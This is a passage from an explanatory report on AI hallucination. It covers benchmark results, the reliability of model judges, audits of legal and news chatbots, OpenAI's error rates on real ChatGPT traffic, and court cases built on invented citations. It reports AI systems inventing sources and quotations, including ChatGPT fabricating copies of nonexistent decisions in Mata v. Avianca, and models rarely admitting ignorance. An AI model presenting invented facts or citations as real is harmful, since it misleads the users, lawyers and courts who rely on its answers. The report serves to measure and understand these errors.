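Search removed most of the bad references. Among claims with a sound reference, the unsupported share fell from about 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2-thinking, and from 74% to 24% for Opus 4.5. Fan and colleagues suggest that models find a paper's title but can't open the PDF, so they make up its contents. They also noticed that Claude cited encyclopedias much more often than GPT, which cited more research papers, and they think this likely explains the gap. If so, part of Claude's lead comes from choosing sources that are easier to read, which a researcher may not count as an advantage.

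In the three cited fields, models hallucinated more in later turns. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes, and found that between 3% and 20% of the wrong references from the first turn came up again. Other causes probably contribute, since most of the wrong references did not return. The follow-up questions also asked for more specific points, which may be harder. In programming, models hallucinated less in later turns, as conversations narrowed from building a whole program to repairing one function.

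GPT-5.2's hallucination rate in law fell from 46.4% with no reasoning before answering to 28.8% with a little. With more reasoning, the rate rose to 33.5% at the medium setting, then fell to 25.7% at the highest. DeepSeek's reasoning models scored about the same as its ordinary models.

Fan and colleagues ran a separate test of 350 short questions, some about things they had invented and others about real but obscure ones. For example, they asked about a nonexistent artwork called "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" and about a real one from a local gallery. Models declined to answer more often when the item was invented and tended to guess when it was real. This fits Anthropic's finding that a familiar name can switch off a model's default refusal. It also means that a test using only invented names would make models look more careful than they are.

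The benchmark has no recall term. Fan and colleagues argue that judging a fixed number of claims per response stops a model from improving its score by saying less. This limit does keep long responses from dominating the results, but a model that made only five safe claims would still score higher than one that answered the question properly.

### How far to trust a model judge

Nearly all of these scores come from one language model grading another. To check their grading model, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students spend about ten hours assessing the claims in ten responses to research questions, just over 120 claims in total.

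| Comparison | Agreement on the reference | Agreement on support |
|---|---|---|
| One student and the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge and the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with search and the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE and the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

The HalluHard judge performs best on the harder question, but it leads SAFE by about seven claims. In the legal domain, a person who reviewed 100 of the judge's verdicts agreed with 86% of those on support.

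Some of the disagreement is about how closely a claim must match its source. When a model credited a psychologist's book with advice on coaching students, the judge rejected the sample questions because they weren't in the book, while the students evaluating the answer accepted them as a fair application. The judge could also be too lenient, as when it passed a claim about a trademark case that stated a broader rule than the court had. SAFE sometimes rejected true claims because the supporting passage wasn't in the snippets.

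Whether such errors matter for a ranking depends on how they are distributed. Let h be the true hallucination rate, m the share of hallucinations that the judge misses, and f the share of sound claims that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is

h(1 − m) + (1 − h)f

If two models have true hallucination rates of 60% and 62%, and the judge's m and f are both 12%, the measured rates are 57.6% and 59.1%. The gap is smaller, but the order is correct. If the second model formats its references in a way that lowers f to 6% for that model, its measured rate drops to 56.8% and it wrongly ranks ahead of the first. On HalluHard, only 1.9 points separate Opus 4.5 from Gemini 3 Pro without search, so a small difference in how the judge treats the two could reverse their order.

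Judges treat models differently. Some accept long wrong answers, and a judge may favour text from its own family of models. For this reason, Google's first FACTS test averaged the verdicts of Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude. Averaging helps when the judges have different biases, but it doesn't correct a mistake they share, such as accepting a popular myth as fact. HalluHard uses GPT-5-mini as its judge, and the same model wrote its research and medical questions. Claude still came first with search, so any favouritism towards OpenAI's models wasn't strong enough to put one of them first.

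Other parts of the test set-up also affect the results. Vectara used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to detect hallucinations with the same prompt template as an earlier study and got significantly different results. Vectara was arguing for its own detector, but the discrepancy is still worrying. When *FactAlign* replaced SAFE's Google search with Wikipedia, the two versions' counts of supported claims had a correlation of 0.93. The correlation was lower, at 0.82, for unsupported claims, which are the errors a hallucination test is meant to find.

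The gaps between the top models on a leaderboard are often smaller than the measurement error. The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth* lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 62.1 and GPT-5 at 61.8, but sampling error alone makes Gemini 3 Pro's score on the document part uncertain by about two points in either direction. Very low hallucination rates are even less reliable. If a model hallucinates in 1% of its summaries and the judge wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones, the measured rate will be close to 3%, and about two-thirds of the flagged summaries will be sound.

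## False statements by deployed systems

Researchers write benchmark questions for tests, but users ask chatbots about their own court cases, pensions and elections, and some act on the answers. Evidence about this kind of use comes from audits, developers' checks of real conversations, lists of errors that judges and reviewers have noticed, and a few well-documented disputes. Only the audits and developers' checks can give an error rate, because they also count correct answers.

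### Audits of legal tools and chatbots

By 2023 several companies were selling legal research tools that search a database before answering. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations, and Casetext said this method was "eliminating" hallucinations. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford tested such claims. They registered their plan in advance so that they couldn't adjust it to suit the results, then asked three tools more than 200 questions. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research on 33%. GPT-4, without a legal database, hallucinated on 43%. Searching helped, as it did on HalluHard, but it did not eliminate hallucinations as advertised.

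An answer counted as hallucinated if it stated the law incorrectly or cited a source that didn't support it, so some hallucinated answers may have been right about the law. Ask Practical Law AI also gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions. More than two in five of its remaining answers were hallucinated, and by that measure it looks much worse than Lexis+ AI. Some of the questions contained false premises, and a lawyer's everyday questions may be easier. The figures also describe products from 2024, although UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still gives them in the present tense. beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) reports that Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, compared the sellers' past and present marketing and concluded that most had overclaimed and later backtracked, at least implicitly.

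The largest audit of AI answers to news questions is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) produced with the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries reviewed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31%, and major accuracy errors in 20%. These figures come from *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. That headline overstates the finding, because the 45% includes answers with sourcing problems, which may contain no factual error.

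The 20% figure combines invented details with outdated information, so even this is not a hallucination rate. Crediting a news outlet with something it never reported, which most people would call a hallucination, counts as a sourcing problem. No one can separate these errors using the published totals.

Gemini also raised the overall rate considerably, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. If the four assistants gave about the same number of answers, the average for the other three was about 35%. ASIS International reports that 72% of Gemini's answers had a significant sourcing problem, compared with less than 25% for each of the others. On questions about BBC news, the share of answers with significant problems was 51% in an earlier BBC study and 37% in this one.

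A chatbot's headline failure rate can be much higher than its rate of false statements. In an audit, the startup Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. It judged that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but that only about 36% contained a factual error, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Forum AI graded the answers with its own model, so the 36% depends partly on how well that model checks facts.

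For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. That would be about 7,700 answers if each chatbot answered each question once a day. Because 22 questions are a very small sample of what people ask, this design is much better at showing whether answers change from day to day than at estimating a general error rate.

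Full Fact called the overall picture mixed. The chatbots answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive ones, unlike GPT-3 on TruthfulQA. They did sometimes apply the rules of one part of the UK to all of it. Several of the errors appear in TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the audit:

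| Chatbot's answer | The facts | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Keir Starmer is prime minister (DeepSeek, 15 September) | Andy Burnham took over in July | Outdated |
| Asylum seekers receive £8.86 a week (Gemini and Claude, among others) | The rate changed to £9.95 in June 2025 | Outdated |
| England last won a major football tournament in 2022 (several, on some days) | The women's team won again in 2025 | Outdated |
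| 12,210 people arrived in small boats in the first half of 2026 (Gemini, 4 August) | The figure wrongly includes arrivals on 1 August | Miscalculated |

Gemini subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from 14,526, the total up to 1 August. The subtraction was correct, but the result included one day too many. None of these answers contains an invented person, product or source. All four count as hallucinations under OpenAI's definition, but at least the outdated ones do not under the grounding definition.

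SimpleQA avoids questions whose answers change, so it misses the outdated answers that Full Fact kept finding. Someone who plans a budget around the old asylum rate has the same problem whether the model invented the figure or took it from an old page. The remedy differs, though, because a model can avoid an outdated answer by checking a current official page.

Which?, the British consumer organisation, asked chatbots for the best savings rates, and ChatGPT recommended a product that did not exist. ChatGPT also referred a question about lost pensions to the Pensions Advisory Service, which has closed. Which? scored Gemini 67% for overall accuracy, and ChatGPT and Perplexity 58% each.

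The Open Data Institute tested language models on UK public services with about 22,000 prompts, and the results agree better with the benchmarks. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that the models rarely admitted that they didn't know something.

### Errors in real ChatGPT conversations

Developers can measure errors on real users' questions. For the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, OpenAI took prompts from ChatGPT's traffic and let its models browse the web to answer them. A grading model, also with web access, then checked the factual claims in the answers.

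| Model | Wrong claims, share of all claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The share of wrong claims includes minor errors. If this share is an average over all claims, gpt-5-thinking made about one wrong claim for every three responses, but only about one response in 21 contained a major error. Both GPT-5 models made fewer errors per response than the models they replaced, but also slightly fewer correct claims.

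OpenAI asked people to judge some of the same claims, and they agreed with the grading model about 75% of the time. After reviewing the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grading model was generally better at finding errors. That may be true, but the disagreement rate of about 25% is higher than any error rate in the table. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement because the conversations are private.

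The absolute figures changed sharply in a later card. Aigazine, an AI news site, reports from the GPT-5.2 card that GPT-5 Thinking made errors in 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of responses. Since August, the rate per claim had fallen by three-quarters, while the rate per response had risen by half. The most likely reason is a change in the prompts or the grading, so only figures from the same card are comparable. In the GPT-5.2 card, GPT-5.1 Thinking made more errors than GPT-5 Thinking, at 1.5% of claims and 8.8% of responses, and GPT-5.2 Thinking made the fewest, at 0.8% and 5.8%.

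OpenAI's claims about GPT-5.5 Instant, which became ChatGPT's default model in 2026, are harder to interpret because they give only relative reductions in errors. Peters reports in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* that the model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts about medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Readers can't tell from these figures how many errors remain, since a 52.5% reduction could be a fall from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to 0.95%.

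Users can flag only the errors they notice, and they are least likely to notice errors in subjects they know little about. If most of the flagged answers came from earlier versions, the flagged conversations consist mostly of questions on which those versions failed, so a new model could do better on them without being more accurate in general.

Models that do better on benchmarks also do better on real traffic. On public tests of long answers, OpenAI measured error rates with browsing of about 1% for gpt-5-thinking and 5% for o3, and gpt-5-thinking also did better on ChatGPT traffic. But error rates on real traffic were higher than on the tests, by a factor of about four and a half for gpt-5-thinking and two and a half for o3. The public tests cover well-documented people and subjects, whereas users also ask about last week's news and obscure products. SimpleQA instead overestimates errors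 in real use, since gpt-5-thinking without search answered 40% of its questions wrong, far above the share of real conversations in which it made a major error.

### Counting invented citations

Courts provide the longest public record of hallucinations, because judges publish their decisions. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, usually an invented citation. It also includes a few in which a party's use of AI was never confirmed. The list grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December (eDiscovery Today, *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot*, 2025). The database itself showed 1,455 on 17 May 2026, and Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) reports 2,334 by 23 November.

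It would be easy to read this as a record of models getting worse. But the number of recorded cases is a product of several quantities:

recorded cases = F × e × u × r

F is the number of filings that people prepare with AI, e is the share in which the AI invents something, u is the share of those that nobody corrects before filing, and r is the share of the uncorrected ones that a judge notices and that end up in the database. In a hypothetical example, 100,000 filings with e = 2%, u = 50% and r = 20% would produce 200 cases. The total would double to 400 if people prepared twice as many filings with AI, if judges noticed twice as many of the uncorrected ones, or if the models invented things twice as often. Only the last would mean that the models had become worse. The total could rise even while the models improved, if AI use grew faster than e fell.

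eDiscovery Today doubted that better detection explained the growth in 2025, because in that case people should also have found many more cases from 2023 and 2024. This is a good argument against the idea that Charlotin had simply become better at finding decisions. It doesn't rule out more alert judges, though, because a judge who missed an invented case in 2023 wrote no decision about it for anyone to find later.

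In 2026 the number of cases per quarter began to fall. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools. It could also be that lawyers are more careful, or that judges no longer think invented citations are worth discussing.

Part of the fall is also due to delay in adding cases to the database. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, found 2,184 cases on the database's page as of 10 October. By 23 November the list had gained 150 cases, but it contained only 117 from the fourth quarter. At least 33 of the additions were therefore decisions from earlier quarters, and the latest figures will probably also rise as more cases are added.

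Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) used the same database to argue that the problem was accelerating. It counted 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, more than the 526 in all of 2025. Both readings can be correct, because the number of cases was much higher at the start of 2026 than in most of 2025 and then declined.

In Vaquill's count of 1,492 American cases, people representing themselves were responsible for 885 and lawyers were involved in 587. For 466 of the lawyers' cases, the database lists the tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified", so it can't be used to rank chatbots. ChatGPT is the tool named most often, as would be expected if lawyers simply used it most.

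Legal Reader also breaks down 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented citations, 26% misrepresented a real case and 20% were false quotations. By contrast, when models could search, their answers to HalluHard's research questions contained far more unsupported claims than bad references. This may be partly because many people who file invented cases use chatbots without search. Judges also find invented cases more easily than misdescribed ones, because a quick search shows that a case doesn't exist, while someone has to read the decision to notice a misdescription.

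Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* estimates that there is one documented hallucination per 41,000 American cases, based on the 955 it knew of and about 40 million cases filed since January 2023. Clio, which sells software to law firms, acknowledges that many invented citations go unnoticed. The larger problem is that most of the 40 million cases may not have involved AI at all, so the figure reflects how rarely courts discuss hallucinations, not how often AI-assisted filings contain them. Charlotin told Robert that there were not "that many cases, all things considered".

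Counts of British cases depend heavily on the method. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) gives 59 British cases in Charlotin's database. By late October, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had reached 100 by including suspected cases. A Bureau of Investigative Journalism search of judgments published in 2026 found at least 25 cases in England and Wales, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). One of the 25 involved an alarming use of AI but not an invented citation: a police officer asked Microsoft's Copilot to write a "tear-jerking" victim statement.

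Scientific papers contain invented references too. In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting machine-written text, reported that it had checked the 4,841 papers accepted by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. It confirmed 100 invented references in 51 of them (about 1%). The rate must be higher among papers whose authors used AI, but the number of such papers is unknown. All 51 papers had passed peer review, so their reviewers evidently didn't look up every reference.

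### How false statements reach a decision

In *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers relied on ChatGPT for research in an injury claim against an airline. Their filing cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned these decisions, the two men at first defended them and submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. According to Charlotin's entry on the case, the fine was for failing to check the citations and later making misleading statements, not merely for the original error. The judge did not rely on the invented decisions.

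A lawyer in Louisiana repeated part of this mistake three years later. After a clerk found invented quotations in his draft, he asked Claude, which had written the draft, to correct them, and he filed the result without reading it. The Straits Times reports that the judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations and fined him $1,000. The experiments on self-checking give a reason to expect errors to remain when a model corrects its own draft.

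A person may rely on a model without choosing to use one. In late 2026 a senior British prosecutor cited a nonexistent case to the High Court, and the Guardian understood that it came from an AI answer displayed during an internet search. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the newspaper's account, in which two judges call her explanation "unsatisfactory".

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a popular example of the dependence that Weidinger and colleagues had warned about, but it may be a poor example of hallucination. In November 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. He relied on this, and the airline refused the discount because its policy didn't allow claims after travel. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible and awarded him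 about C$812. The conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT, and the tribunal did not establish what kind of program the chatbot was, so it may have been repeating a badly written stock answer.

The ruling still matters for companies that use language models. The security researcher Bruce Schneier, whom Willison (2026) quotes, argues for the same principle, that a company should be liable for its AI's inaccurate summaries because it would be liable if human writers had produced them.

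The Australian government paid Deloitte about A$440,000 for a report on a system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. After the report was published in 2025, a university researcher noticed that it cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used GPT-4o, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The government said that the recommendations had not changed, which would mean that they did not depend on the invented sources.

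The New York Times made the same kind of error. Willison reproduces a correction in which the newspaper admitted that a remark it had attributed to the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre was an AI-generated summary of his views.

In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the suit accused Mark Walters, an American radio host, of embezzling money. The journalist checked the statement, soon found that it was untrue, and published nothing. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. In May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for the company in *Walters v. OpenAI*, partly because the journalist had not believed the statement and ChatGPT had warned him that it could be wrong.
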